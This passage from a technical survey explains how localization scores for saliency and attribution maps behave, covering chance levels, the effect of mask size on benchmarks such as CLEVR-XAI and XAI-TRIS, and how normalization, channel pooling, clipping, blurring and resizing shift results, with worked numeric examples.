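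Serianni, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Attention IoU*, wanted a version of IoU that could also compare two continuous maps with each other. They first divide each map by its sum. If p and q are the results,

$$\text{Attention-IoU} = \frac{\sum_i p_i q_i}{\sum_i \left(\frac{p_i + q_i}{2}\right)^2}$$

The score is 1 for identical maps and 0 for maps that don't overlap. When a map evenly marks a share s of the mask, the score simplifies to 4s/(1 + 3s). The four-pixel map scores 0.57, more than twice its ordinary IoU, so this score still penalizes partial coverage, but less than IoU does.

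Serianni and colleagues tested the score on birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. They trained 20 networks at each level of correlation between bird type and background and compared Grad-CAM maps with masks of the birds. As the share of birds on their usual background rose from 50 to 100 percent, the score fell from 0.72 to 0.42, and accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background fell from 0.81 to 0.21. They describe the two declines as almost exactly proportional, but the score fell by 42 percent and accuracy by 74 percent. They needed to show that the score falls when the networks rely more on the background, and it does, but it can't measure how much more they rely on it.

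Mean z-scored relevance subtracts the map's mean from every pixel, divides by the map's standard deviation and averages the results over the mask. Adding a constant to the map therefore doesn't change the score. The highest possible score for a mask fraction p is √((1 − p)/p), which is 2.3 for the example image but 6.1 for the average single-object mask in CLEVR-XAI, so small masks can dominate an average over images.

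Squared error scales the map to a maximum of 1 and averages its squared difference from the mask over all pixels, so lower is better. Like pixel accuracy, it can give an empty map a good score, which is 0.16 in the example and would be 0.026 with that CLEVR-XAI mask. Using absolute differences instead, as in the training penalty of Rao and colleagues, can reverse the order of two maps. Map B beats A on squared error (0.100 compared with 0.150) but loses on absolute error (0.200 compared with 0.152), where it also does worse than an empty map.

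#### Near and far misses

None of these scores depends on how far a misplaced pixel is from the mask. Suppose the planted square is in the middle of the example image, and two maps each put all their relevance on a single pixel outside it. In the near miss, this pixel touches the middle of one side of the square. In the far miss, it is in a corner of the image.

| Score | Map A | Map B | Map C | Near miss | Far miss |
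|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 0.250 | 0.784 | 0.795 | 0 | 0 |
| Attention-IoU | 0.241 | 0.804 | 0.883 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean z-scored relevance | 0.51 | 1.77 | 1.74 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| Squared error (lower is better) | 0.150 | 0.100 | 0.063 | 0.170 | 0.170 |
| Earth mover's score | depends on layout | depends on layout | depends on layout | 0.78 | 0.49 |

Mass accuracy and IoU at half the maximum are also 0 for both misses. Only the last row separates them. (The pointing game could do so as well, but only with a margin.)

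The earth mover's distance treats the map as a pile of earth and the mask as the place where it should go. It is the smallest total of mass times distance needed to turn one into the other. In XAI-TRIS, Clark and colleagues scale the map and the mask to the same total, measure straight-line distances between pixels, and convert the cost into a score:

$$\text{score} = 1 - \frac{\text{transport cost}}{\delta_{\max}}$$

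Here δ_max is the largest distance between any two pixels, which is 9√2 = 12.7 in the example image. For a map with a single non-zero pixel, the cost is that pixel's average distance to the 16 mask pixels, which is 2.8 for the near miss and 6.5 for the far miss.

The score also stays fairly high when the map covers only part of the mask. If the single pixel were one of the four in the middle of the square, the score would be 0.88, compared with an IoU of 0.0625. Clark and colleagues say they wanted to give less weight to omitted mask pixels than to false positives, though they concede that the score doesn't ignore omissions completely.

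The drawback is a narrow range. The worst possible map puts all of its relevance in a corner, and for this mask it scores 0.49. A difference of 0.05 between two methods is therefore larger than it looks. The worst score also depends on where the mask is, which makes averages hard to compare between datasets.

Whether distance should matter depends on the error. It seems fair to be lenient if a coarse Grad-CAM map is off by a few pixels. But the smoothed backgrounds in XAI-TRIS are supposed to test whether a method marks suppressor pixels, which help a model subtract noise and tend to lie close to the tetromino. In those 64 by 64 images, moving a perfect map 10 pixels to the side would lower a distance-based score by only 10/89, to 0.89. Mass accuracy would count every pixel outside the mask as fully wrong.

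## What would an uninformative map score, and how does mask size change that?

The chance level of a metric is the score a map would get if it carried no information about the model or the image. For most localization metrics, the chance level depends on mask size. For example, a mass accuracy of 0.5 is about 19 times the chance level for the average single-object mask in CLEVR-XAI, but below chance for a mask that covers 60 percent of the image.

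### Deriving the chance levels

Let a = K/N be the fraction of pixels inside the mask. In the pointing game, a randomly placed peak lies in the mask with probability a. In a random ranking, each of the top K pixels is in the mask with probability a, so the expected rank accuracy is also a. A uniform map gives every pixel the same score, so its mass accuracy is exactly a. Independent random noise has the same mass accuracy on average, because each pixel's expected share of the total is 1/N.

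For IoU, chance also depends on how many pixels the thresholded map keeps. A random region that covers a share q of the image overlaps the mask on about qa of the image, so

$$\text{IoU} \approx \frac{qa}{q + a - qa}$$

With size matching, q = a, and the IoU becomes a/(2 − a). The IoU rises with q, reaching a when the region covers the whole image. Marking more pixels is therefore enough to raise an uninformative map's IoU.

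The ROC area is 0.5 for any mask, because a random mask pixel outscores a random outside pixel half of the time.

| Score | a = 0.01 | a = 0.16 | a = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing game without tolerance | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| Pointing game, default tolerance, 224 by 224 image | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.81 |
| Pointing game, default tolerance, 128 by 128 image | 0.09 | 0.37 | 0.98 |
| Mass accuracy | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.60 |
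| Rank accuracy | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| Average precision (approximately) | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| Size-matched IoU | 0.005 | 0.087 | 0.43 |
| IoU of the whole image | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| ROC area | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The rows with tolerance assume a square mask in the middle of the image and TorchRay's default tolerance of 15 pixels. This tolerance enlarges a square of side s from s² to s² + 56s + 640 pixels. In the smaller image, it raises the chance level ninefold for the smallest mask and makes nearly every peak a hit for the largest.

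In the example, map A's mass accuracy of 0.833 is about five times chance, but its rank accuracy of 0.0625 is below chance.

If a score's chance level on each image is the fraction of the image that the mask covers, its chance level for a dataset is the average of those fractions. For the photographs that Nishankar and colleagues used, the chance level is 0.59 for the pointing game with boxes and 0.18 for the share of relevance inside the objects' outlines.

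### Why the computed chance level can be wrong

These derivations assume that an uninformative map has no positional bias, but many real maps tend to peak near the centre of the image, where masks also tend to be.

Placing the planted square at random doesn't solve this problem. A 4 by 4 square has 49 possible positions in a 10 by 10 image, and each of the four central pixels falls inside the square in 16 of them. A map that always peaks at the same central pixel therefore scores 16/49, or about 0.33, in the pointing game. That is twice the mask fraction, while a map that always peaks in the same corner scores 0.02. Keeping the square off the outermost pixels leaves only 25 positions, 16 of which still cover the central pixel, so the score of the centre-peaking map rises to 0.64. The RIGID problems in XAI-TRIS have a similar bias, since the whole tetromino must fit inside the image.

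The highest pixels in smooth or blocky maps form clumps, which tend to lie mostly inside or mostly outside the mask. If the clumps are equally likely to be anywhere, the expected rank accuracy is still a, but the average size-matched IoU goes up. In the extreme case, the top K pixels match the mask perfectly with probability a and otherwise miss it completely. The average IoU is then a instead of a/(2 − a), which is almost twice as high for a small mask. The median rank accuracy in this case is 0 whenever a is below 0.5, so chance levels should be compared with means, not medians.

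It is safer to measure the chance level by generating random maps with the same structure as the real ones and scoring them with the same code. In *Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models*, Han and Kim (2026) did this for ultrasound videos of the heart. For Grad-CAM, one could fill the coarse grid with random numbers and enlarge it as usual.

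Another option is to score each real map against the mask of a different image. This keeps the maps' smoothness and centre bias, so you don't have to model them. It doesn't work for the LIN, MULT and XOR problems in XAI-TRIS, because all images in each of these problems have the same mask.

*READ* illustrates why a measured chance level is useful. One of its experiments scored attributions over time on instructional videos, where the mask was the stretch of the clip that shows a particular step. Random maps had 50 percent of their relevance inside the step. Integrated Gradients had 50.0 to 50.2 percent across the three network sizes, so it was no better than chance at locating the step. Layer-CAM, a relative of Grad-CAM, had only 34 to 45 percent, possibly because it is biased towards the start of the video. On another dataset, Layer-CAM's highest-scoring frame was the first one in 87 percent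 of clips.

The random maps' peaks fell inside the step in 44, 50 and 52 percent of clips in the comparisons for the three network sizes. Random maps don't depend on the network, so the differences come only from the random numbers. Averaging over several random maps per clip would estimate the chance level more precisely.

The same experiment is also a rough check on the IoU formula. It kept the top quarter of the frames, and the steps covered about half of the clip on average, so q = 0.25 and a = 0.5. The formula gives 0.20, and the random maps scored 0.17 to 0.18. Variation in step length probably explains part of the gap, since it lowers the average IoU.

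### Baselines that don't use the model

Fixed maps and simple image filters are useful baselines alongside random maps. If one of them gets the same score as an attribution method, the score is not evidence that the method reflects what the model does. In the original pointing game on VOC, always pointing at the image centre came within ten percentage points of the plain gradient.

#### Constant maps

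In *What You See is What You Classify*, Stalder, Perraudin and colleagues (2022) compared six attribution methods with constant maps on 210 VOC photographs with outlined objects. They calculated IoU without a threshold, by dividing the sum of the pixelwise minimum of map and mask by the sum of the pixelwise maximum. A map of all ones then scores the fraction of the image that the mask covers, which averaged 33.7 percent. For VGG16, Grad-CAM (28.8), RISE (28.6) and iGOS++ (24.1) all scored lower.

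A map of all zeros has an IoU of 0 but a pixel accuracy of 66.3 percent. RISE and two other methods had lower pixel accuracy. Only Stalder and colleagues' method, which trains a second network to produce the maps, beat both constant maps, but it beat neither with ResNet-50 on COCO photographs.

Because a constant map scored higher, these IoU scores alone are not evidence of good localization. A method that scores below a constant map could still be informative, though. Grad-CAM's pixel accuracy was 70.5 percent, higher than the empty map's, and its low IoU may just mean that it marks too little of each object.

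#### Edge filters and the raw image

For XAI-TRIS, Clark and colleagues compared 16 attribution methods with four baselines:

- the Sobel filter, which detects edges from first derivatives of the brightness
- the Laplace filter, which detects them from second derivatives
- uniform random noise
- the image itself, with negative values set to zero.

Attribution methods failed most clearly on two of the twelve datasets, RIGID and XOR with smoothed backgrounds, where the Laplace filter beat nearly all of them. On RIGID, the filter had the highest earth mover's score and mass accuracy for the fully connected network and nearly the highest for the convolutional one. By rank accuracy, however, most attribution methods beat the baselines for most combinations of network and dataset. Clark and colleagues show these results as box plots and don't count how often attribution methods lost to a baseline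 overall.

The Laplace filter does well on these images because the background is much smoother than the tetromino. Clark and colleagues blurred the noise with a standard deviation of 10 pixels but the shape with only 1.5, so the second derivative is probably largest around the shape's edges. They caution that the tetrominoes in RIGID are very conspicuous. This explanation is less convincing for XOR, where the shape's weight α was only 0.1 and the Laplace filter still beat nearly all the methods.

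To see how well an edge filter can do in the running example, suppose the planted square is white on a black background and a Laplace filter compares each pixel with its four direct neighbours. In absolute value, the square's four corner pixels score 2, its eight other border pixels score 1, and the 16 outside pixels that share a side with the square also score 1. All other pixels score 0. The filter gets 1 in the pointing game and 0.5 in mass accuracy, slightly more than map B. Its rank accuracy is also 0.5 if ties are averaged, far better than map A's.

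An edge filter gets a lower rank accuracy when the shape is larger. For a 16 by 16 square in a 64 by 64 image, its mass accuracy is still 0.5, but its expected rank accuracy drops to 0.26 because most of the mask is now interior, where the filter gives 0. This may be why the attribution methods in XAI-TRIS compare better with the baselines on rank accuracy.

### Larger objects in CLEVR-XAI

Mask size can also change how methods rank. Arras and colleagues found this when they calculated mass accuracy for all correctly answered simple questions and again for only those whose target object has more than 1,000 pixels.

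| Method | All targets | Targets above 1,000 pixels | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.85 | 0.91 | 1 to 1 |
| Excitation Backprop | 0.80 | 0.88 | 2 to 2 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.80 | 3 to 5 (tied) |
| SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.80 | 4 to 5 (tied) |
| Guided Backprop | 0.58 | 0.76 | 5 (tied) to 9 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.58 | 0.83 | 5 (tied) to 3 |
| VarGrad | 0.58 | 0.80 | 5 (tied) to 5 (tied) |
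| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.82 | 8 to 4 |
| Gradient×Input | 0.43 | 0.77 | 9 to 8 |
| Deconvnet | 0.18 | 0.42 | 10 to 10 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.29 | 11 to 11 |

Integrated Gradients is 0.22 ahead of the plain gradient across all targets but 0.02 behind it on large targets. The change is smaller in rank accuracy, where the gradient moves from eighth place to a tie for eighth and Integrated Gradients moves from a tie for third to fourth.

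#### Which pixels count towards the 1,000

The 1,000-pixel cutoff, like the mask sizes given earlier, refers to the reduced images of 128 by 128 pixels, where it is 6.1 percent of the image. In the original renderings, it would be only 0.65 percent. The object sizes confirm this reading. Arras and colleagues write that the cutoff removed all objects in the "small" category. The largest of these has 548 pixels in the reduced images, which is below the cutoff, but would have around 5,000 in the originals.

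The cutoff is strict even for objects in the "large" category, which average 679 pixels with a standard deviation of 286. If their sizes are roughly normally distributed, only about one in eight large objects passes, which leaves about 2,500 questions.

#### Size, difficulty or both?

Arras and colleagues introduced the cutoff to study question difficulty and to exclude large objects partly hidden behind others, because questions about those are harder to answer. The remaining objects are big, mostly unobstructed and probably close to the camera, so mask size may not explain the whole change.

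There is some evidence that difficulty is not the main reason for the gradient's rise. On questions the network answered with very high probability, the gradient's mass accuracy was still only 0.51.

Part of the rise follows directly from the formula. Suppose a map gives the average mask pixel ρ times as much relevance as the average pixel outside. Its mass accuracy is then

$$\frac{\rho a}{\rho a + 1 - a}$$

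For the average mask fraction of 0.026, the gradient's score of 0.49 corresponds to a ρ of about 36. With the same ρ, its score on a 1,000-pixel object would be 0.70. So the gradient's score should increase a lot on larger objects even if its maps are no better at separating the object from the rest of the image.

The same calculation for Integrated Gradients gives a ρ of about 91 and a predicted score of 0.86 at 1,000 pixels, but the actual score was 0.80. The estimate is rough because it treats an average over many images as a single typical image. Still, it suggests that Integrated Gradients separates large objects from their surroundings less well than small ones. This may be because the method puts most of its misplaced relevance on other objects, which are still in the scene when the target is large.

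### Why Grad-CAM fails on small masks

Grad-CAM computes its map on a grid whose cells are larger than many of the objects in CLEVR-XAI. The network has four convolutional layers, each with 3 by 3 kernels, a stride of 2 and no padding, so the grid shrinks from 128 cells per side to 63, 31, 15 and finally 7. Each of the final 49 cells represents about 334 pixels of the image, while the average small target has 189.

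Enlarging the map makes this worse. Bilinear interpolation turns a single active cell into a bump that is highest at the cell's centre and reaches zero at the centres of the neighbouring cells. The best possible map for a small object consists of one such bump, centered exactly on the object. For a square object away from the image's edges, this limits mass accuracy to roughly the following values:

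| Object size in pixels | Highest possible mass accuracy |
|---|---|
| 40 (smallest target) | 0.10 |
| 189 (average small target) | 0.37 |
| 428 (average target) | 0.66 |
| 1,000 | 0.96 |

The coarse grid explains only part of Grad-CAM's failure. On targets above 1,000 pixels, where the grid hardly limits the score, Grad-CAM's mass accuracy was still just 0.29. Arras and colleagues suspect that Grad-CAM loses information when it averages the gradient over the whole grid.

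Rank accuracy depends even more on object size. Grad-CAM's median rises from 0.01 on all targets to 0.58 on the large ones, and its mean rises from 0.17 to 0.55. On all targets, Grad-CAM's mean is better than chance, well above the average mask fraction of 0.026. Its median is below that fraction because its smooth maps often miss a small object entirely. They sometimes cover much of it, though, so the mean is the fairer comparison.

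### Correcting for chance

The simplest correction divides the score by the chance level. Kohlbrenner and colleagues' size-weighted version of attribution localization divides the share of relevance inside the box by the share of the image the box covers. For map A, this gives 0.833/0.16 = 5.2, so the mask has 5.2 times as much relevance as it would in a uniform map.

The highest possible ratio is 1/a, so averaging ratios over masks of different sizes is misleading. In CLEVR-XAI, the limit is 410 for the smallest single-object mask and 8 for the largest. A map with 10 percent of its relevance on the smallest object gets a ratio of 41 and counts five times as much in the average as a perfect map of the largest object. Dividing the average score by the average chance level avoids this.

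Another correction is the rescaling that Baer's package uses for the precision-recall area, which sets chance to 0 and leaves a perfect map at 1:

$$\frac{\text{score} - \text{chance}}{1 - \text{chance}}$$

Han and Kim point out that the adjusted Rand index, which measures how well two groupings agree, uses the same idea. Map A's mass accuracy becomes (0.833 − 0.16)/0.84 = 0.80, and its rank accuracy becomes −0.12. The negative sign shows that the ranking is worse than random.

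Rescaling has the opposite weakness, because failures on large masks can dominate the average. A map that misses the mask completely scores −0.01 if a = 0.01 but −1.5 if a = 0.6, which is enough to cancel out one and a half perfect scores.

The ratio ρ from the previous calculation can also serve as a correction. It is the inverse of the 2015 outside-to-inside ratio and equals 26 for map A. It stays the same across mask sizes if a method spreads its errors evenly over the background, but it has no upper limit, so a few nearly perfect maps can dominate an average.

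To compare the corrections, suppose the experimenter adds a black border that enlarges the example image to 40 by 40 pixels, and map A is 0 everywhere on the border. The mask fraction falls from 0.16 to 0.01.

| Version of map A's mass accuracy | 10 by 10 image | 40 by 40 image |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 0.833 | 0.833 |
| Divided by chance | 5.2 | 83 |
| Rescaled | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Average inside divided by average outside | 26 | 495 |

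Rescaling seems the best of these for a single summary number, because adding an empty border to the image hardly changes the score. Dividing by the chance score raises the map's score for leaving the border empty, which would be reasonable only if saliency methods tended to mark such borders.

After any of these corrections, the gradient would still rank above Integrated Gradients on large objects in CLEVR-XAI and below it on all objects, because the corrections adjust every method in nearly the same way within a group of images with similar masks. If the ranking depends on mask size, a single corrected average won't show it.

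The alternative is to report scores separately for each mask-size group, next to the chance level. Map A's raw mass accuracy of 0.833 would then appear in a group of masks that cover, say, 10 to 20 percent of the image. CLEVR-XAI already divides naturally into 20,393 questions about small objects, with an average chance level of 0.012, and 19,368 about large ones, with an average of 0.041.

Excluding large masks is less informative. *Restricting the Flow* limits box size, which keeps the chance level of its rank-based score below 0.33, but a score of 0.3 can still be close to chance for a photograph with a large box and 30 times chance for one with a small box.

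## How do normalization and post-processing change the score?

Most studies alter a saliency map before scoring it, and they often mention the changes only briefly. The effect of a change on the score depends mostly on whether it alters the pixels' ranking by saliency. If the ranking stays the same, so do the pointing game, rank accuracy, ROC area and average precision scores, but scores that use the pixels' values can still change a lot.

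| Step | Pointing game | Rank accuracy | Mass accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking absolute values or only positive values | can change | can change | can change |
| Channel pooling | can change | can change | can change |
| Dividing by the maximum or the sum | same | same | same |
| Adding a constant | same | same | changes |
| Squaring a non-negative map | same | same | changes |
| Clipping the highest values | changes only through ties | changes only through ties | changes |
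| Blurring or enlarging the map | can change | can change | can change |
| Resizing the mask | can change | can change | can change |

IoU with a threshold at a fraction of the maximum behaves like mass accuracy in this table.

### Signs

In an example image with four pixels, the two inside the mask score +6 and −2, and the two outside score +1 and −4. The table shows the share of relevance inside the mask under three rules, and what happens if the last pixel changes slightly.

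| Last pixel | Absolute values | Positive values only | Signed sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.615 | 0.857 | 4 |
| −4.9 | 0.576 | 0.857 | 40 |
| −5.1 | 0.567 | 0.857 | −40 |

The signed version fails because its denominator, the total signed relevance, can pass through zero. For Integrated Gradients, completeness makes this total equal to f(x) − f(x′), so the signed score would become very large in magnitude whenever the model's outputs for the image x and the baseline x′ are close, wherever the relevance lies.

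The other two rules are stable, but they can produce different pointing-game results as well as different shares. If the last pixel scored −7, taking absolute values would move the peak outside the mask and turn a hit into a miss.

The absolute and positive-only scores also differ in how they depend on the class being explained. In a two-class model with a single output, the gradient map for one class is the negative of the map for the other. Flipping all four signs in the first row leaves the absolute score at 0.615, but the positive-only score drops from 0.857 to 2/6 = 0.333. Anyone who counts only positive values therefore needs to state whether they explained the predicted class, the true class or always the same one.

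The rule for negative values can also change what a method's name refers to. Grad-CAM normally sets negative values to zero, but Chen and colleagues kept them in their experiments on voltage waveforms and scored the absolute values, as they did for the other signed maps. In the four-pixel example, these two treatments give scores of 0.857 and 0.615.

### Channel pooling

Arras and colleagues found no consensus on how to merge three colour channels into one score, so they tried ten rules. Six work directly on the three values, and the other four first set negative values to zero. The second group has four rules rather than six because three of the original six become identical once no value is negative.

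To show how much the rules can differ, suppose pixel P is the mask and has channel scores 3, −1 and −2, while pixel Q is outside the mask and has scores 2, 2 and 2. In the last column, P and Q are the whole image.

| Pooling rule | P | Q | Mass accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute value of the sum | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Sum, or zero if the sum is negative | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Largest absolute value (maximum norm) | 3 | 2 | 0.60 |
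| Sum of absolute values | 6 | 6 | 0.50 |
| Length of the vector | 3.74 | 3.46 | 0.52 |
| Squared length | 14 | 12 | 0.54 |
| Negatives to zero, then sum | 3 | 6 | 0.33 |
| Negatives to zero, then largest value | 3 | 2 | 0.60 |
| Negatives to zero, then length | 3 | 3.46 | 0.46 |
| Negatives to zero, then squared length | 9 | 12 | 0.43 |

Summing lets the channels' scores cancel, so P disappears from the map although one of its channels has the highest score in the image. The sum of the derivatives correctly measures the effect of brightening all three channels of a grey pixel together, but if the question is whether the model uses the pixel at all, P shouldn't count as irrelevant.

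For mass accuracy, the plain squared length worked best for LRP, Excitation Backprop, SmoothGrad, VarGrad, the gradient and Gradient×Input, while Integrated Gradients and Deconvnet did best with the version that first removes negative values. For rank accuracy, the maximum norm was best for every method that needs pooling, which excludes Grad-CAM because its map has only one channel. Squaring a length doesn't change the order of the pixels, so the ten rules amount to at most eight distinct rules for rank accuracy, apart from ties.

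### Scaling, offsets and powers

Dividing a map by its maximum leaves mass accuracy alone, but other simple transformations can reorder the three example maps:

| Transformation | Map A | Map B | Map C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, or divided by the maximum | 0.833 | 0.444 | 0.879 | C, A, B |
| 0.2 added to every pixel | 0.593 | 0.383 | 0.575 | A, C, B |
| Square root | 0.366 | 0.361 | 0.864 | C, A, B |
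| Square | 0.997 | 0.615 | 0.842 | A, C, B |
| Fourth power | 1.000 | 0.865 | 0.703 | A, B, C |

The pointing game and the ranking of the pixels are the same in every row.

#### Why squaring usually helps

Whether squaring raises the score depends on where the map's high pixels are. Let m be the mass accuracy before squaring and m₂ the mass accuracy after. Then

$$\frac{m_2}{1-m_2} = \frac{m}{1-m}\cdot\frac{h_{\text{in}}}{h_{\text{out}}}, \qquad h = \frac{\sum R_i^2}{\sum R_i}$$

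where h is an average pixel score in which each pixel counts in proportion to its own score. For map A, h is 30 inside the mask and 0.4 outside, so squaring raises the score almost to 1. For map C, h is 2 inside and 2.7 outside because of the stray pixel, so squaring lowers the score.

As the power increases, the highest pixel accounts for nearly all of the sum, and mass accuracy approaches the pointing game score, which is 1 for maps A and B and 0 for map C. With powers close to zero, all non-zero pixels count almost equally, so mass accuracy approaches the share of non-zero pixels that lie in the mask. This share is 0.06 for map A, 0.29 for B and 0.75 for C.

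On CLEVR-XAI, the gradient variant with the best mass accuracy used squared derivatives, and the best pooling rule squared them again. The scored map contains fourth powers of the derivatives, so a derivative twice as large counts sixteen times as much. The same is true of SmoothGrad and VarGrad, except that they average over noisy copies between the two squarings. LRP's relevance was squared only once. The high exponent may be one reason the gradient's mass accuracy varies much more between images than LRP's.

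An attribution method can also sharpen a map while computing it. *Playing the Network Backward* describes a relative of LRP with a temperature setting. At each layer, the method distributes relevance in proportion to the inputs' contributions raised to the power 1/temperature, so a lower temperature gives the largest contributions a larger share. On the vision transformer ViT-B/16, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.3 raised the share of relevance inside the object from 0.461 to 0.723.

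#### Offsets and min-max scaling

Min-max scaling subtracts the map's lowest value and divides by the new maximum, so the map runs from 0 to 1. The division doesn't affect the scores, but the subtraction can change mass accuracy. The three example maps already have a minimum of 0, so min-max scaling does nothing to them. If someone first added 0.2 to every pixel, min-max scaling would restore the original scores.

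Subtracting the minimum can be a reasonable correction for methods such as RISE, whose maps are positive almost everywhere, but it makes the score depend on the lowest pixel. If a single pixel of the raised map A were 0, the minimum would be 0 and subtracting it would not remove the offset.

Min-max scaling distorts the score much more if the map still has negative values. Suppose one of the zero-relevance pixels outside the mask in map C scores −3 instead. Counting only positive values gives a mass accuracy of 0.879, and taking absolute values gives 0.792. Min-max scaling of the signed map raises every zero-relevance pixel to 0.5, half the new maximum, which gives a mass accuracy of only 0.222, not far above the chance level of 0.16. This scaling preserves the pixel ranking, so rank accuracy wouldn't reveal the mistake.

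Nishankar and colleagues took absolute values and then min-max scaled every map so that the metrics would assess where the relevance lies, not differences in scale. Dividing by the maximum would have been enough for that. Subtracting the minimum probably made little difference to their shares of relevance, because they calculated these only for gradient and CAM methods, whose maps usually contain values at or near zero.

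Shifting an image's pixel values before computing any map can also change the score. Arras and colleagues scaled pixel values to run from 0 to 1, so the grey background of the CLEVR scenes has values well above zero. Gradient×Input multiplies the derivative by these values. Centring the images on zero would have brought both the background values and their relevance close to 0. Arras and colleagues expect this would have improved the method's score.

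### Clipping

People often clip a map's most extreme values before displaying it, because otherwise a few bright pixels make the rest look black. Clipping before scoring can change the result completely. Suppose the top 1 percent of pixels, which is one pixel in the example image, gets the value of the next-highest pixel:

| Score | Map A | Map B | Map C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass accuracy before clipping | 0.833 | 0.444 | 0.879 |
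| Mass accuracy after clipping | 0.063 | 0.444 | 0.913 |
| Highest pixels after clipping | 16, of which 1 in the mask | 16, all in the mask | 13, of which 12 in the mask |

Map A loses nearly all of its score because its spike is now no higher than the specks. Map C gains a little because its stray pixel drops from 3 to 2. In the pointing game, C was a miss, but thirteen pixels now tie for its maximum. It becomes a hit if the software accepts any tied pixel, and has a 92 percent chance of a hit if the software draws one at random. Rank accuracy stays the same for all three maps because the ties don't cross the boundary between the 16th and 17th pixels.

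Clipping is defensible if extreme values come from numerical noise. But map A's spike may be real signal, and a percentile cut-off can't distinguish signal from noise.

Saving a map as an 8-bit image has a related effect on low values. The format has only 256 levels, so anything below about 0.2 percent of the maximum becomes 0. If map A's spike scored 300 instead of 30, its specks would all be saved as 0. The saved map would then have a mass accuracy of 1, and most of its top 16 pixels would be tied at zero.

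### Blurring and averaging

Blurring moves relevance across the edge of the mask. Suppose a map has the same score on every pixel of a 4 by 4 mask and zero elsewhere, and each pixel is replaced by the average of the 3 by 3 block around it. Along each axis, 5/6 of the relevance stays inside the mask, so mass accuracy falls from 1 to 25/36, or about 0.69. Rank accuracy stays at 1 because every mask pixel keeps at least 4/9 of the original score, while no outside pixel gets more than 1/3 of it.

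Blurring can help noisy maps a lot, provided it comes before the sign step. Suppose every mask pixel scores +1 and the outside pixels alternate between +1 and −1 in a chessboard pattern. If the map is averaged over 2 by 2 blocks aligned with the planted square, each block outside the mask contains two pixels of each sign and averages to 0, so the mass accuracy is 1. If absolute values are taken first, every pixel scores 1, so averaging has no effect and the mass accuracy is 0.16. Keeping only positive values first gives 16/58 = 0.28.

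Rao, Böhle and Schiele, who designed the DiFull test, found in 2022 that smoothing the finished maps considerably improved localization for some attribution methods. A likely reason is that derivatives often change sign from one pixel to the next, so smoothing makes neighboring positive and negative values cancel.

Three papers from 2026 allow a related comparison between the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image instead of over neighbouring pixels. All three used photographs, not planted signals.

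| Source | Network | Pointing game, gradient to SmoothGrad | Share of relevance, gradient to SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nishankar and colleagues | ResNet-50 | 0.82 to 0.97 | 0.44 to 0.46 |
| Nishankar and colleagues | ViT-B/16 | 0.65 to 0.85 | 0.30 to 0.40 |
| Kim and colleagues | VGG16 | 0.793 to 0.845 | 0.394 to 0.363 |
| Kim and colleagues | ResNet50 | 0.654 to 0.888 | 0.370 to 0.396 |
| *Playing the Network Backward* | ViT-B/16 | 0.361 to 0.706 | 0.411 to 0.517 |

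The pointing game score improves in every row, usually by a lot, while the share of relevance improves less and gets worse in one. This makes sense if averaging mainly removes isolated spikes, because a single spike can decide where the map peaks but often holds only a small part of the total relevance. Nishankar and colleagues' pointing game scores are so high because they used object boxes as the target.

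*Playing the Network Backward* also averaged the maps of an LRP variant over 50 transformed copies of each image, to remove the grid pattern that vision transformers leave in maps. The share of relevance barely changed, from 0.509 to 0.520, but the share of the top k pixels inside the object rose from 0.699 to 0.752, and the pointing game score rose from 0.724 to 0.761. Averaging took about 50 times as long per image.

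A study's figures don't always show whether it blurred its maps before scoring them. Arras and colleagues blurred the maps in their colour overlays with a standard deviation of 2 percent of the image size, about 2.6 pixels, but scored the unblurred maps.

### Changing the resolution

The interpolation rule affects how much of a coarse map's relevance falls inside a mask. Suppose only one cell of a Grad-CAM grid is active and it covers a square object exactly. If the software copies the cell's value to every pixel in it, the mass accuracy is 1. Bilinear interpolation keeps only 3/4 of the relevance inside along each axis, so the mass accuracy is 9/16, or 0.56. Copying has a drawback in the pointing game, because all pixels in the highest cell tie for the maximum, which is 1,024 pixels for a 7 by 7 grid in a 224 by 224 image.

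Kim and colleagues provide some evidence on how much a finer grid helps. They computed maps at several resolutions with LayerCAM and their own method, Sharing Ratio Decomposition (SRD), then enlarged all the maps to 224 by 224 pixels. SRD traces each feature back to the pixels that formed it.

| Method and grid | VGG16, pointing game | VGG16, share of relevance | ResNet50, pointing game | ResNet50, share of relevance |
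|---|---|---|---|---|
| LayerCAM, 7 by 7 | 0.869 | 0.425 | 0.934 | 0.411 |
| LayerCAM, 28 by 28 | 0.865 | 0.435 | 0.941 | 0.423 |
| SRD, 7 by 7 | 0.945 | 0.424 | 0.946 | 0.544 |
| SRD, 28 by 28 | 0.948 | 0.566 | 0.952 | 0.579 |
| SRD, 224 by 224 | 0.925 | 0.561 | 0.953 | 0.576 |

On VGG16, increasing the map from 7 to 28 cells per side raises SRD's share of relevance by 0.14, while its pointing game score hardly changes. Full resolution brings no further gain. LayerCAM gains only about 0.01 from the finer grid, so low resolution isn't the only thing limiting its score. These comparisons also change more than resolution, because a finer LayerCAM map comes from an earlier layer, where the network has computed different features.

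#### Resizing the mask

When Arras and colleagues shrank their masks, they kept every pixel that contained any part of the object, which enlarges small masks the most in percentage terms. An object L pixels wide that is not lined up with the pixel grid touches L + 1 pixels along each axis. A 6 by 6 object therefore gets a mask of 49 pixels instead of 36, or 36 percent more, while a 20 by 20 object gets 441 instead of 400, or 10 percent more.

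The extra pixels matter most for methods that highlight edges. The Laplace filter from the earlier example puts half of its total score just outside the planted square. If the mask gained one row and one column, the filter's mass accuracy would rise from 0.5 to 0.75 without any change to the map. Arras and colleagues wanted the masks to include the objects' borders, which the resizing blurs. This is sensible because the network also saw the blurred image, but a stricter rule would give lower scores.

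### Cases that drop out

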